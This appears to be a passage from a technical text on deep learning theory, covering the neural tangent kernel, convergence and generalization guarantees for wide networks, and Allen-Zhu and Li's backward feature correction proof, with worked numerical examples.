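$$f(w;x)\approx f(w_0;x)+\langle\nabla f(w_0;x),\,w-w_0\rangle.$$

If this approximation holds throughout training, SGD in effect fits a linear regression on the features $\nabla f(w_0;x)$ instead of the input $x$. The random initial weights determine these features before training starts, so the problem is convex and the theory of linear regression applies. Theorists call this the kernel regime.

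### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose SGD takes one step on an example $(x',y')$, with half the squared error as the loss. To first order, the output at any other input $x$ changes by

$$\eta\,(y'-f(w;x'))\,K(x,x'),\qquad K(x,x')=\langle\nabla f(w;x),\nabla f(w;x')\rangle.$$

The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. It measures how much training on one input changes the prediction at another. Summed over all training steps, these changes make the linearised network's prediction at $x$ equal to its initial output there plus a weighted sum of the values $K(x,x_i)$ over the training inputs $x_i$. Methods that predict with such sums, for a fixed $K$, are called kernel methods.

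For a two-layer ReLU network with trained hidden weights, inputs of length 1 and infinitely many neurons, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019), by Arora and colleagues, gives the closed form

$$K(x,x')=\langle x,x'\rangle\,\frac{\pi-\arccos\langle x,x'\rangle}{2\pi}.$$

The fraction is the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs. The kernel is 0.5 for an input paired with itself, 0.465 for two inputs 10 degrees apart and 0 for perpendicular inputs.

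### Why the training loss shrinks by a constant factor

Let $u$ be the vector of predictions on the $n$ training inputs, $y$ the vector of labels and $H$ the matrix with entries $K(x_i,x_j)$. For a linearised network, a full gradient step on $\tfrac12\|u-y\|^2$ gives

$$u_{k+1}-y=(I-\eta H)(u_k-y).$$

Each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector of $H$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. If the smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_0$, is positive and $\eta$ is at most one over the largest, the error shrinks most slowly along the eigenvector for $\lambda_0$, so each step multiplies the size of the whole error by at most $1-\eta\lambda_0$. The number of steps needed to reach a training loss of $\varepsilon$ then grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which optimisation theorists call linear convergence.

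With two training inputs 10 degrees apart, the eigenvalues are 0.965 and 0.035. The larger one determines how fast the error shared by the two predictions shrinks, and the smaller one determines how fast the difference between their errors shrinks. With $\eta=1$, a single step removes 96.5% of the shared error, but reducing the difference to 1% of its initial size takes 130 steps. Similar inputs therefore take much longer to fit when their labels disagree.

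In a network of finite width, $H$ changes as the weights move. Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, prove that it changes too little to matter in a wide two-layer ReLU network. They assume bounded labels and inputs of length 1, no two of them parallel, which guarantees that the infinite-width matrix has $\lambda_0>0$. If the width is at least of order $n^6/(\lambda_0^4\delta^3)$ and the step size is of order $\lambda_0/n^2$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

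$$\|u_k-y\|^2\le\Big(1-\frac{\eta\lambda_0}{2}\Big)^k\|u_0-y\|^2.$$

The proof combines two limits on how far a neuron moves. A neuron can switch between active and inactive on an input $x$ only if its initial value satisfies $|\langle w,x\rangle| < r$, where $r$ is the distance its weights move, and this has probability at most $0.8r$. As long as no neuron moves farther than order $\delta\lambda_0/n^2$, so few switch that the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ stays above $\lambda_0/2$. The error then falls exponentially, so the gradients soon become tiny and no neuron moves farther than order $\sqrt n\,\|u_0-y\|/(\lambda_0\sqrt m)$ in total. If $m$ is large enough, this distance is below the first limit, so the eigenvalue bound holds throughout training.

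For $n=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the required width is at least $10^{25}$, ignoring constants, since $\lambda_0$ cannot exceed 0.5. Du and colleagues used only the simplest probability bounds and expected that better ones would reduce this width. In their simulations with 1,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions and random labels, training became faster as the width grew, fewer neurons switched and the largest distance any neuron moved fell, as predicted. The theorem also covers random labels, so it can establish a small training loss but not a small population loss.

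### What keeps the kernel constant

For smooth activations, the derivative bounds keep the kernel $K$ nearly constant. In the two-layer tanh network from the section on smoothness, moving the weights a distance $r$ changes each gradient by at most $0.77\,r/\sqrt m$. Since the gradients have length at most 1, $K$ changes by at most $1.54\,r/\sqrt m$, which is about 0.015 for $r=1$ and $m=10{,}000$. Liu and colleagues also prove that the kernel is exactly constant only if the output is exactly linear in the weights.

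They use this to dispute a common explanation, "lazy training", in which the kernel stays constant because the weights hardly move. In their two-layer example, each weight moves only by order $1/\sqrt m$, but the weight vector as a whole moves a distance of order 1 at any width. Small changes in individual weights also don't guarantee a constant kernel. Applying a tanh to the network's output $f$ multiplies $K(x,x)$ by the square of the tanh's slope at $f$. If training moves $f$ from 0 to 1, this factor falls by 82%, however wide the network is and however little each weight moves. Gradient descent can still provably fit the training data in such networks, because linear convergence only requires the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ to stay above a positive constant.

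### Deep ReLU networks and semi-smoothness

In a deep ReLU network, a neuron that switches on or off also changes the inputs of every later layer. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, bound this effect for $L$-layer networks whose training inputs have length 1 and are at least $\theta$ apart. If the width is polynomial in $n$, $L$ and $1/\theta$, both gradient descent and SGD reach a training loss of $\varepsilon$ in $\mathrm{poly}(n, L, 1/\theta) \cdot \log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps.

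The proof rests on two inequalities that hold close to the initial weights. Let $F$ be half the sum of the squared training errors of a network with one output. The gradient satisfies

$$\|\nabla F(w)\|^2\ge c\,\frac{\theta m}{n^2}\,F(w),$$

so it can vanish only where the loss is zero, and the region contains no saddle points or bad local minima. To show that a step in the gradient's direction lowers the loss, the proof replaces smoothness, which fails for ReLU, with semi-smoothness:

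$$F(w+v)\le F(w)+\langle\nabla F(w),v\rangle+a\sqrt{nm\log m}\;\|v\|\sqrt{F(w)}+b\,nm\,\|v\|^2.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are polynomial in the depth, and $\|v\|$ is the largest factor by which the change to any one layer can stretch a vector. Ordinary smoothness would have only the second error term. The term with $\sqrt{F(w)}$ allows for neurons that switch during the step, since a kink causes an error proportional to the distance moved, not to its square. This term disappears as the network fits its data. Its coefficient also grows only like $\sqrt m$, up to a logarithmic factor, while the second term's coefficient grows like $m$, so a wider network comes closer to ordinary smoothness.

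With norm bounds alone, the factor by which the layers stretch a signal could grow exponentially with depth. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that with random initial weights, the factor for a stack of $L$ layers is only of order $\sqrt L$, so the width they require is polynomial in the depth. They don't state the exponents, but they acknowledge that the polynomials are large, mainly because they analyse the kinks in the worst case.

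SGD normally takes a number of steps polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, even on convex losses. Here it needs only order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps, because some setting of the weights near initialisation fits every example, so the gradient noise goes to zero as the loss does.

*Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) follows the kernel matrix from layer to layer and bounds the width at which the matrix comes close to its infinite-width limit. According to Allen-Zhu and colleagues, the result covers full gradient descent with smooth activations, and its running time is exponential in the depth for fully connected networks but polynomial for residual networks, whose layers add their output to their input. They dispute that this shows residual networks have an exponential advantage, since their own bound is polynomial for both kinds.

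Later work reduced the required widths considerably. According to Li and colleagues, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi showed that linear convergence only requires the number of parameters to exceed roughly $n^2$. For the simulated data above, with $n=d=1{,}000$, this means a two-layer network of about 1,000 neurons instead of $10^{25}$. For classification with the logistic loss, Ji and Telgarsky replaced the assumption on $\lambda_0$ with a margin between the classes, and the required width then grows only logarithmically with $n$.

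### From the training set to unseen data

In the kernel regime, the capacity bound for linear functions applies almost directly. Suppose the network starts with output zero. The smallest weight change that makes the linearised network fit the labels has squared length

$$B^2=y^\top H^{-1}y.$$

Linear functions with weights of length $B$ and features of squared length 0.5 have Rademacher complexity at most $B/\sqrt{2n}$. Arora and colleagues' bound on the population loss of wide two-layer ReLU networks has the same form. Up to constants and smaller terms, it is $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y/n}$.

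Unlike a bound based on the architecture alone, this one depends on the labels. For the two inputs 10 degrees apart, $B^2$ is 2.1 if both labels are 1 and 57 if they are $1$ and $-1$. The trace of $H$ is $n/2$, so for random labels of $\pm1$ the average of $B^2$ is at least $2n$. The complexity is then about 1 or more, and the bound is vacuous, as any valid bound must be for random labels. If similar inputs mostly share a label, the bound can be much smaller.

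The weak point is the assumption that $\lambda_0$ is positive. Li and colleagues cite a result by Su and Yang that $\lambda_0$ tends to zero as the training set grows, because new inputs fall closer and closer to old ones. The required width is polynomial in $1/\lambda_0$, so it grows faster with $n$ than it appears to from the formula.

Cao and Gu (2019) study deep ReLU classifiers trained by SGD on fresh samples. They compare the network with a random feature model, the best linearised network within some distance $D$ of the initial weights. Since the network's output is nearly linear in the weights, a convex loss is nearly convex in them too, and the one-pass argument of the previous section gives an excess loss of order $D/\sqrt n$ over this model. Online-to-batch conversion then bounds the population loss. With $D=B$, the result has the same form as Arora and colleagues' bound. The width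 must be of order $n^7$, which is $10^{28}$ for 10,000 samples.

Li and colleagues improve the rate from $1/\sqrt n$ to $1/n$ for deep ReLU classifiers trained by full gradient descent. They assume the same kind of margin $\gamma$ as the two-layer ReLU result of the previous section: some direction $v$ of length 1 in weight space satisfies $y_i\langle v,\nabla f(w_0;x_i)\rangle\ge\gamma$ for every training example. Moving a distance of $2\log T/\gamma$ along $v$ brings the training loss below $1/T$, and gradient descent stays close to the resulting network. Only networks in that neighbourhood count towards the Rademacher complexity, which is of order $1/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ up to factors of depth and logarithms. Because the logistic loss is smooth and the training loss is almost zero, the gap is of the order of the complexity squared. The population loss, averaged over the steps, is then at most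 of order

$$\frac{L^6}{n\gamma^2},$$

up to logarithms. The dependence on $n$ and $\gamma$ is the best possible, but the depth factor is costly. With $L=10$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the expression only falls below 1 beyond four million samples. The training guarantee requires a width of order $L^{16}/\gamma^8$, a factor of $L^6$ less than earlier work, but the population bound needs a further factor of $n^3d$. For $n=10{,}000$ and $d=10$, that makes about $10^{31}$ neurons per layer.

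Their experiment used a two-layer network with 128 neurons, on data where the label depends on two of $d$ coordinates and $1/\gamma$ is of order $d$. The test error was about $0.15\,d^2/n$, consistent with the predicted dependence on $n$ and $\gamma$. This is limited support because the experiment does not test the dependence on depth, and for $d=6$ the distribution has only 64 distinct inputs.

### The best possible rate for a deep network

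These classification results assume that the classes are separable. For regression with noisy labels, Zhou and colleagues (June 2026) prove that a single fully connected deep network with smooth activations attains the best possible rate of kernel methods. The inputs have length 1 and the labels lie in $[-1,1]$. The result covers both gradient descent and SGD, which train the hidden weights on the squared loss.

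The rate depends on two properties of the infinite-width kernel $K$. Over the input distribution, $K$ has eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ with corresponding eigenfunctions, which play the same part as the eigenvectors of $H$. Let $c_i$ be the coefficient of the target function $\mathbb E[y\,|\,x]$ on the $i$-th eigenfunction. The assumptions are that for some $\gamma\in[0,1]$ and $s>0$,

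$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda}\le c\,\lambda^{-\gamma}\ \text{ for all }\lambda>0,\qquad \sum_i\frac{c_i^2}{\lambda_i^{2s}}\le C_0^2.$$

The first sum roughly counts the eigenvalues above $\lambda$, so $\gamma$ (which no longer denotes the margin) measures the kernel's capacity. The assumption always holds with $\gamma=1$. The exponent $s$ measures the target's regularity. The larger $s$ is, the less the target may depend on eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues. For $s\ge1/2$, the target belongs to the kernel's function space.

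After $T$ steps of size $\eta$, kernel gradient descent has learned the components with eigenvalues above about $1/(\eta T)$. The rest of the target contributes an error of order $(\eta T)^{-2s}$, and label noise in the learned components contributes $(\eta T)^\gamma/n$. The two are equal at $\eta T=n^{1/(2s+\gamma)}$, which gives an excess risk of order

$$n^{-2s/(2s+\gamma)}$$

up to logarithms, provided $2s+\gamma>1$. This rate is minimax-optimal, meaning that no method has a faster one on all problems that satisfy the two conditions. For $n=10{,}000$, $s=1/2$ and $\gamma=1$ it is 0.01, with $\eta T=100$. For a more regular target and a smaller kernel, say $s=1$ and $\gamma=1/2$, it is 0.0006.

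To transfer the rate to a network, Zhou and colleagues bound the average squared difference between the predictions of the trained network and those of kernel gradient descent. It is at most of order

$$\frac{C^Ld\,(\eta T)^4}{m}\ \text{ for gradient descent},\qquad \frac{C^Ld\,(\eta T)^5}{m}+\eta\ \text{ for SGD},$$

where $C$ depends on the activation. The proof goes from the trained network to its linear approximation, from there to kernel gradient descent with the finite network's own kernel, and finally to the infinite-width kernel. The last step uses two new results. The finite kernel differs from its limit by at most order $\sqrt{d/m}$, for all pairs of inputs at once, and a difference of $\epsilon$ between two kernels changes the predictions after $T$ steps by at most order $(\eta T)^2\epsilon$. Earlier proofs for two-layer networks analysed the random finite-width kernel directly,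 which is much harder for deep networks because the gradients of different layers depend on one another.

The proof needs a network wide enough to make these differences as small as the optimal rate. A companion paper, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), proves the same rate for deep ReLU networks. The table gives the required widths, without constants and logarithms, and includes an earlier result by Nguyen and Mücke for two-layer networks. The ReLU formulas hold for the numbers in the last column and up to about 40 layers; in general, another term can dominate.

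| Network and algorithm | Width | $s=\tfrac12$, $\gamma=1$, $n=10{,}000$, $d=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer, smooth, gradient descent | $d^5n^{\max(2s,\,3-4s)/(2s+\gamma)}$ | $10^7$ |
| Deep, smooth, gradient descent | $C^Ld\,n^{(2s+4)/(2s+\gamma)}$ | $C^L\cdot10^{11}$ |
| Deep, smooth, SGD | $C^Ld\,n^{(2s+5)/(2s+\gamma)}$ | $C^L\cdot10^{13}$ |
| Deep, ReLU, gradient descent | $L^{14}n^{(6s+12)/(2s+\gamma)}$ | $L^{14}\cdot10^{30}$ |
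| Deep, ReLU, SGD | $L^{20}n^{(6s+12)/(2s+\gamma)}$ | $L^{20}\cdot10^{30}$ |

The ReLU widths are so large because the kinks slow the kernel's convergence to a rate of order $m^{-1/6}$. Reducing the squared difference tenfold takes a thousand times as many neurons, compared with ten times for smooth activations. However, the ReLU result depends only polynomially on depth. If $C$ were 10, the gradient descent width for ReLU would be smaller than the width for smooth activations beyond about 42 layers.

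In the example, as for the two-layer networks of the previous section, SGD computes about a hundredth as many single-example gradients as full gradient descent. But the theorems require a network a hundred times wider for SGD, with ten thousand times as many weights, so SGD would need a hundred times more computation overall. There is no evidence that such widths are necessary. Zhou and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on five-dimensional inputs and found that, even at widths from 64 to 512, the predictions of wider networks followed the infinite-width kernel more closely.

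Both papers also make the output start at exactly zero by initialising half of the last hidden layer as a copy of the other half, with output weights of opposite sign. The gradient with respect to all earlier layers is then zero at the start, so only the last hidden layer contributes to the kernel. To first order, the theorems describe a network that trains one layer on top of random ones, even though gradient descent updates them all.

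### What the kernel regime leaves out

The main objection to this theory is that it leaves out feature learning. The kernel depends on the architecture and the random initial weights but not on the data, so a network in this regime can learn how to weight its initial features but cannot learn better ones. For some targets, every kernel method needs far more samples than a network that learns features.

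In 2019, a kernel derived from an infinitely wide convolutional network classified about 77% of CIFAR10 test images correctly, compared with about 96% for a trained residual network. Feature learning may not account for the whole gap, because the residual network also benefited from techniques such as data augmentation. But a theory in which trained networks match their kernels cannot explain why the networks do better.

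The theory explains, above all, why training from random weights fits the data even though the loss is not convex. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that practical training often leaves the neighbourhood their theorems cover. But when they measured the loss around the path of SGD for image classifiers on CIFAR10, the gradient was still large enough, and following it still lowered the loss, as their two inequalities predict. They also note that a network in this regime generalises at least as well as its kernel, which gives a lower bound on what wide networks can learn in polynomial time. Zhou and colleagues make this bound precise for regression and name substantial feature learning as the important open problem.

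## A complete proof beyond kernels: deep networks that learn layered polynomials

Allen-Zhu and Li first posted *Backward Feature Correction* in 2020 and published a revised version in 2023. The paper proves a guarantee for networks that must learn features in their hidden layers. The proof combines truncation, derivative bounds, a covering argument and escape from saddle points.

### The target and the learner

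The neurons of the target network square their inputs. Let $g_0^\star=x$, and let $g_1^\star$ contain the squares of the coordinates of $x$ minus their means. For $\ell=2,\dots,L$, with squares taken coordinate by coordinate,

$$s_\ell^\star=\sum_{j}W^\star_{\ell,j}\,g_j^\star,\qquad g_\ell^\star=(s_\ell^\star)^2,\qquad f^\star(x)=\sum_{\ell=2}^L\alpha_\ell\sum_i g^\star_{\ell,i}(x).$$

Each layer from the third on takes input from the layer directly below it and, through a skip connection, from at least one layer further down. The $k_\ell$ hidden features in $s_\ell^\star$ are polynomials of degree $2^{\ell-1}$, so the output has degree $2^L$. The numbers $1=\alpha_2>\alpha_3>\dots$ determine how much each layer contributes to the label. The training data contain only $x$ and $f^\star(x)$, not the hidden features.

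Even for $L=3$ and $d=100$, a general polynomial of this degree has about 350 billion coefficients. But each layer is a quadratic function of the features below it, which is much easier to learn once those features are known.

The learner has the same layered form, with two trainable weight matrices per layer. A narrow matrix $K_\ell$, with $k_\ell$ rows, computes the features $s_\ell$ that higher layers use. A wide matrix $W_\ell$, with $m$ rows, computes the layer's contribution to the output. Between layers, a fixed random matrix turns the $k$ features into $k(k+1)/2$ random combinations, and the network squares these.

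That many squares are needed because the next layer may use any quadratic function of the features. For example,

$$x_1^4+x_2^4=\tfrac15(x_1^2+2x_2^2)^2+\tfrac15(2x_1^2-x_2^2)^2.$$

A layer that has learned only the two squares on the right fits $x_1^4+x_2^4$ perfectly, but the next layer cannot build $(x_1^4+x_3)^2+(x_2^4+x_4)^2$ from them. With three random squares of the form $(a_ix_1^2+b_ix_2^2)^2$, the next layer can recover $x_1^4$ and $x_2^4$ separately.

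Training minimises the regularised objective

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f^\star(x_i)-\tilde f(x_i)\big)^2+\sum_{\ell=2}^L\Big(\lambda_\ell\|K_\ell^\top K_\ell-W_\ell^\top W_\ell\|_F^2+\mu_\ell\big(\|K_\ell\|_F^2+\|W_\ell\|_F^2\big)\Big),$$

where $\tilde f$ is the learner with truncated activations and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. In the full version, different blocks of $K_\ell^\top K_\ell-W_\ell^\top W_\ell$ have different penalties. These penalties keep the narrow copy of each layer consistent with the wide one, and the last term is weight decay.

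A variant of SGD brings the population loss to at most $\varepsilon^2$ with $n$, $m$ and running time all $\mathrm{poly}(d/\varepsilon)$. If the labels only approximately follow a target network, whose population loss is OPT, the bound becomes $(1+\gamma)\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon^2$ for any constant $\gamma>0$. The full statement requires $\varepsilon^2>\mathrm{OPT}$, so this bound is always more than twice OPT. A version for classification covers labels given by the sign of $x_0+f^\star(x)$, where $x_0$ is an independent normal input.

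### Why kernel methods need so many samples

In a kernel method, the labels affect only the weights on the $n$ functions $K(\cdot,x_i)$, so all predictions lie in an $n$-dimensional space that does not depend on the target.

Allen-Zhu and Li construct a family of targets, each containing the product of $p=2^{L-1}$ randomly chosen coordinates. For inputs with random signs, products over different sets of coordinates are uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular vectors. There are $\binom dp$ such products, and an $n$-dimensional space contains on average at most a fraction $n/\binom dp$ of each one's squared length. If $n\le\binom dp/1000$, a kernel method therefore misses nearly all of the target's product for 99% of the targets.

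For $d=1{,}000$, this threshold is about 41 million samples at $L=3$ and $2.4\times10^{16}$ at $L=4$. In general it is $d^{\Omega(2^L)}$, which exceeds every fixed power of $d$ if $L$ grows with $d$. These figures only illustrate the scale, because the theorem assumes $L\le(\log\log d)/100$, so even $L=2$ requires $\log\log d\ge200$.

A similar lower bound applies to the number of features that linear regression needs, for any fixed set of features. Two-layer networks with polynomial activations of comparable total degree also need more than polynomially many neurons to approximate some of these targets, however they are trained.

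These lower bounds do not cover every alternative to joint training. For example, one could apply a kernel method repeatedly, using each round's output as features for the next. Allen-Zhu and Li give reasons to expect this to fail but do not prove that it does.

### How higher layers correct lower ones

Their main example of why layers cannot simply be trained in order is the target

$$q+0.1\,(q+x_3^2)^2,\qquad\text{where}\quad q=x_1^4+2x_2^4.$$

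Ideally, the lower layer would learn $q$, and the next layer would use it to build the squared term. But a lower layer trained alone finds the best degree-4 approximation to the whole target, including its degree-8 part. Depending on the input distribution, the result might be $(x_1^2+\sqrt{0.1}\,x_3^2)^2+2x_2^4$, where the first feature wrongly includes $x_3$. If training then freezes this layer, the error passes to every later layer.

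With joint training, the higher layer learns to approximate the squared term. This leaves the lower layer a target closer to $q$, so its features improve and give the higher layer better inputs. Allen-Zhu and Li call the lower layer's improvement "backward feature correction".

A target with one variable, $x^4+\alpha x^8$, makes the feedback easy to calculate. Let the lower layer produce $ax^4$ and the upper layer produce $\alpha(ax^4)^2$, so that $a=1$ is exact. For standard normal inputs, fitting the lower layer alone by least squares gives $a=1+99\alpha$, because $\mathbb E[x^{12}]/\mathbb E[x^8]=99$. If the upper layer uses this feature and we refit the lower layer to the remainder, the new value is

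$$a_{\rm new}=1+99\alpha\,(1-a^2).$$

With $\alpha=0.001$, the successive values are 1.099, 0.979, 1.004 and 0.999, but with $\alpha=0.1$ they start at 10.9 and diverge. SGD takes much smaller steps than these full refits, but the example shows why the higher layers' contributions must be small. A coefficient of 0.1 is too large here because the typical size of $0.1x^8$ is 142, compared with 10 for $x^4$. The original example has the same problem with normal inputs, where the best degree-4 approximation has a coefficient of 23.4 on $x_1^4$ instead of 1.

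The theorem therefore assumes that $\alpha_{\ell+1}$ is much smaller than $\alpha_\ell$, a condition that Allen-Zhu and Li call an information gap. Suppose training has reached a loss of $\varepsilon^2$ with the first $\ell$ layers. Then for each $j\le\ell$ there is a rotation $U_j$ such that

$$\mathbb E\|s_j^\star-U_js_j\|^2\lesssim\frac{\alpha_{\ell+1}^2+\varepsilon^2}{\alpha_j^2}.$$

The rotation is harmless because the next layer can undo it. With $\alpha_2=1$, $\alpha_3=0.01$ and $\alpha_4=0.0001$, training only the second layer leaves an error of order 0.01 in its features. Training the third layer as well reduces that error to order 0.0001.

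### From a small loss to the right features

A network can have a small loss without having learned the target's features. For example, a higher layer can have an error in its low-degree terms that a lower layer cancels. The proof rules this out only for networks that SGD reaches in small steps from a point where the features are already roughly right.

The proof begins with the terms of highest degree, which only the highest trained layer can produce. It compares coefficients rather than function values, because the high-degree part of a small function can be large. For standard normal inputs, $\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt d}\sum_i(x_i^2-1)$ has a typical size of order $\epsilon$, but its degree-2 part has mean $\epsilon\sqrt d$. The coefficients of that part have a combined size of only $\epsilon$. If the input distribution varies enough in all directions, a small loss implies that the top-degree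 coefficients of the learner and target are close, up to a factor that depends on the degree but not on $d$.

Matching coefficients still do not determine the weights, because different weight matrices can give the same degree-4 polynomial, as in $(x_1x_2)(x_3x_4)=(x_1x_3)(x_2x_4)$. The skip connections remove this ambiguity by creating products of features of different degrees, in which such exchanges are impossible. The proof works down through these lower-degree terms to identify the remaining weights.

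The narrow matrices $K_\ell$ then prevent a loss of accuracy. If $W_\ell^\top W_\ell$ is within $\epsilon$ of its ideal value, $W_\ell$ itself may be off by $\sqrt\epsilon$, so an error of $10^{-4}$ can become $10^{-2}$. The extra error can lie in directions that the $m$ rows of $W_\ell$ allow but the target does not use. $K_\ell$ has only $k_\ell$ rows, which excludes these directions, so its features are accurate to order $\epsilon$.

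### Truncation and the derivative bounds

All of this applies to the population loss, but SGD minimises the empirical loss. Without truncation, even the empirical loss of a fixed network converges slowly, because high-degree polynomials have heavy tails. The necessary tail bound is called hypercontractivity. For a polynomial $q$ of degree $r$ in normal variables,

$$P\big(|q(x)-\mathbb E\,q(x)|\ge\lambda\big)\le e^2\exp\left(-\Big(\frac{\lambda^2}{c\,\mathrm{Var}\,q(x)}\Big)^{1/r}\right)$$

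for some constant $c$. With $c=1$, this bound falls to one in a million at 16 standard deviations for $r=2$, but only at 63,000 for $r=8$ and 3.9 billion for $r=16$. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a uniform bound for the untruncated network would take at least order $d^{2^L}$ samples, which is $10^{16}$ for $d=100$ and $L=3$.

The learner therefore applies the truncated square from the opening section, with threshold $B_\ell$, to the hidden features it passes to higher layers. Between $B_\ell$ and $2B_\ell$, this function rises smoothly enough to keep its first three derivatives at most of order $B_\ell$ everywhere. The learner does not truncate the final squaring in each layer's contribution to the output.

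To prove that truncation changes little on average, Claim D.1 of the paper's appendix splits the inputs into two groups:

- For extremely large inputs, a crude bound on both networks, of the form $C\|x\|^{2^\ell}$, is enough, because such inputs are so rare that even this bound has a tiny average.
- For all other inputs, the outputs differ by at most some large number $A$, and only if a hidden value exceeds the threshold. Hypercontractivity makes the probability of this much smaller than $\varepsilon/A$.

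The power of $\log(dL/\varepsilon)$ in the required threshold is of order $2^\ell$, so each further layer roughly doubles it.

Claim D.1 assumes that the mean square of every layer's features stays below a level $\tau_\ell$, so the proof has to show that this bound holds throughout training. It first shows that whenever the bound holds and the loss is small enough, the mean square is far below $\tau_\ell$. One small training step changes the mean square only slightly, so the bound still holds afterwards.

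Claim D.6 bounds derivatives through one layer. Suppose that for every order $p$ up to 3, the $p$-th derivatives of $h$ and each $g_i$ are at most $R_0^p$ and $R_1^p$ in size. Then

$$\left|\frac{\partial^p}{\partial x^p}\,h\Big(\sum_i w_ig_i(x)\Big)\right|\le\Big(p\,R_0R_1\sum_i|w_i|\Big)^p.$$

For $h(z)=\sin 2z$ and a single $g(x)=\sin3x$ with weight 1, the bound on the second derivative is $(2\cdot2\cdot3)^2=144$, while the chain rule gives at most $4\cdot9+2\cdot9=54$. The bound is crude, but it can be applied again at the next layer with the result as the new $R_1$.

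Claim D.5 does this for all $L$ layers and obtains a common bound $\Lambda$ on the Lipschitz, smoothness and second-order smoothness constants of the truncated empirical loss. Three squarings remain untruncated, including the one in the squared loss, and their derivatives are bounded only if the inputs are bounded. Claim D.5 therefore holds for samples in which every $\|x_i\|^2$ is at most $d$ times a power of $\log(d/\delta)$, which is very likely under the assumed distributions. The bound $\Lambda$ contains a product over all layers, but it affects only the running time, not the width or the number of samples.

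### From the sample to the population, and back

Proposition D.7 uses a covering argument to show that the population loss exceeds the empirical loss by at most $\epsilon_s$, simultaneously for all weights of bounded norm. It requires the number of samples to be at least of order $P/\epsilon_s^2$, times further factors, where $P$ is the number of parameters.

The loss can still be large on rare inputs, so the proof keeps only the loss on inputs where the error $u=f^\star(x)-\tilde f(x)$ is at most $R_0$ and $\|x\|$ is at most $R_1$. This can only lower the empirical loss, so any upper bound on it still holds. The proof then bounds the expected loss on the remaining inputs.

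As written, this step has a small gap. The proof treats $u^2$, set to zero when $|u|>R_0$, as a Lipschitz function of the weights, but this function jumps from $R_0^2$ to 0 as $|u|$ passes $R_0$. Replacing it with $\min(u^2,R_0^2)$ repairs the argument, because the capped function has no jump and the same estimate bounds the part of $u^2$ above $R_0^2$.

Proposition D.8 gives the reverse inequality, in which the empirical loss exceeds the population loss by at most $\epsilon_s$. It holds only if the weights connecting each layer directly to $x$ and $g_1^\star$ are fixed before the sample is drawn. Truncation limits what a layer receives from trained layers below it, but not what it receives through these direct connections. The output can therefore be large on rare inputs, and how large depends on the direct weights.

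In D.7, the contribution of rare inputs is an expected value, which the tail bound controls for every choice of direct weights. In D.8, it is a random sample average. The proof makes the expected value of this average at most $\delta\epsilon_s/4$, so by Markov's inequality the average exceeds $\epsilon_s/2$ with probability at most $\delta/2$. This is enough for one choice of direct weights, but the sum of these probabilities over a grid with exponentially many points would exceed 1. The other weights can vary freely because the bound on the rare inputs does not depend on them.

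The restriction matters little because the proof uses D.8 only for a comparison network that it constructs from the target. D.8 shows that this network's low population loss carries over to the training set, where the proof needs a low-loss network to compare SGD against.

### Why noisy SGD keeps making progress

When the $K_\ell$ are fixed, the loss is convex in the matrices $W_\ell^\top W_\ell$, although it is not convex in $W_\ell$. If layer $\ell$ receives the vector $v$, it contributes $\alpha_\ell\|W_\ell v\|^2=\alpha_\ell\,v^\top W_\ell^\top W_\ell\,v$ to the output. This term is linear in $W_\ell^\top W_\ell$, and the squared error of a linear function is convex.

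Let $V_\ell$ be the weights of the comparison network. If the comparison network has a lower loss, then by convexity, moving $W_\ell^\top W_\ell$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards $V_\ell^\top V_\ell$ lowers the loss. A random change to $W_\ell$ produces this move up to an error with mean zero and variance of order $\eta/m$. To keep this error small, the proof requires the width $m$ to be at least of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, times further factors.

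The proof combines this with a small change of the matrices $K_\ell$. For the whole objective $F$, including the penalties, the average result while the first $\ell$ layers train is

$$\mathbb E[F_{\rm new}]\le(1-0.7\eta)F+2\eta\,\alpha_{\ell+1}^2.$$

As long as $F$ exceeds $4\alpha_{\ell+1}^2$, some update therefore lowers $F$. As in the section on step counts, second-order smoothness then implies that either the gradient is not small or $F$ curves clearly downward in some direction. Noisy SGD escapes such points in time polynomial in $\Lambda$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $d$.

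The term $2\eta\,\alpha_{\ell+1}^2$ accounts for the part of the target that the first $\ell$ layers cannot represent. Training therefore proceeds in stages. When the loss falls below a set threshold, the algorithm starts training $W_{\ell+1}$. At a lower threshold, it computes a starting value for $K_{\ell+1}$ from a singular value decomposition of a product of blocks of $W_{\ell+1}$, then trains $K_{\ell+1}$ too. It keeps training the lower layers throughout, so they can still improve.

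In the last stage no higher layer is missing, and the objective can fall to $\varepsilon^2$. D.7 then bounds the truncated population objective by $2\varepsilon^2$, and D.1 bounds the original one by $3\varepsilon^2$. Starting with a slightly smaller $\varepsilon$ removes the factor of 3.

### How far the theorem reaches

The covering step requires more samples than parameters. Detecting a loss of order $\varepsilon^2$ requires $\epsilon_s$ of the same order, so the sample size grows like $md/\varepsilon^4$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is $10{,}000\,md$ before logarithms and other factors, while a single layer that takes all $d$ inputs has about $md$ weights. "Overparameterised" therefore means wider than the target here, and the result cannot explain why networks with more parameters than samples generalise.

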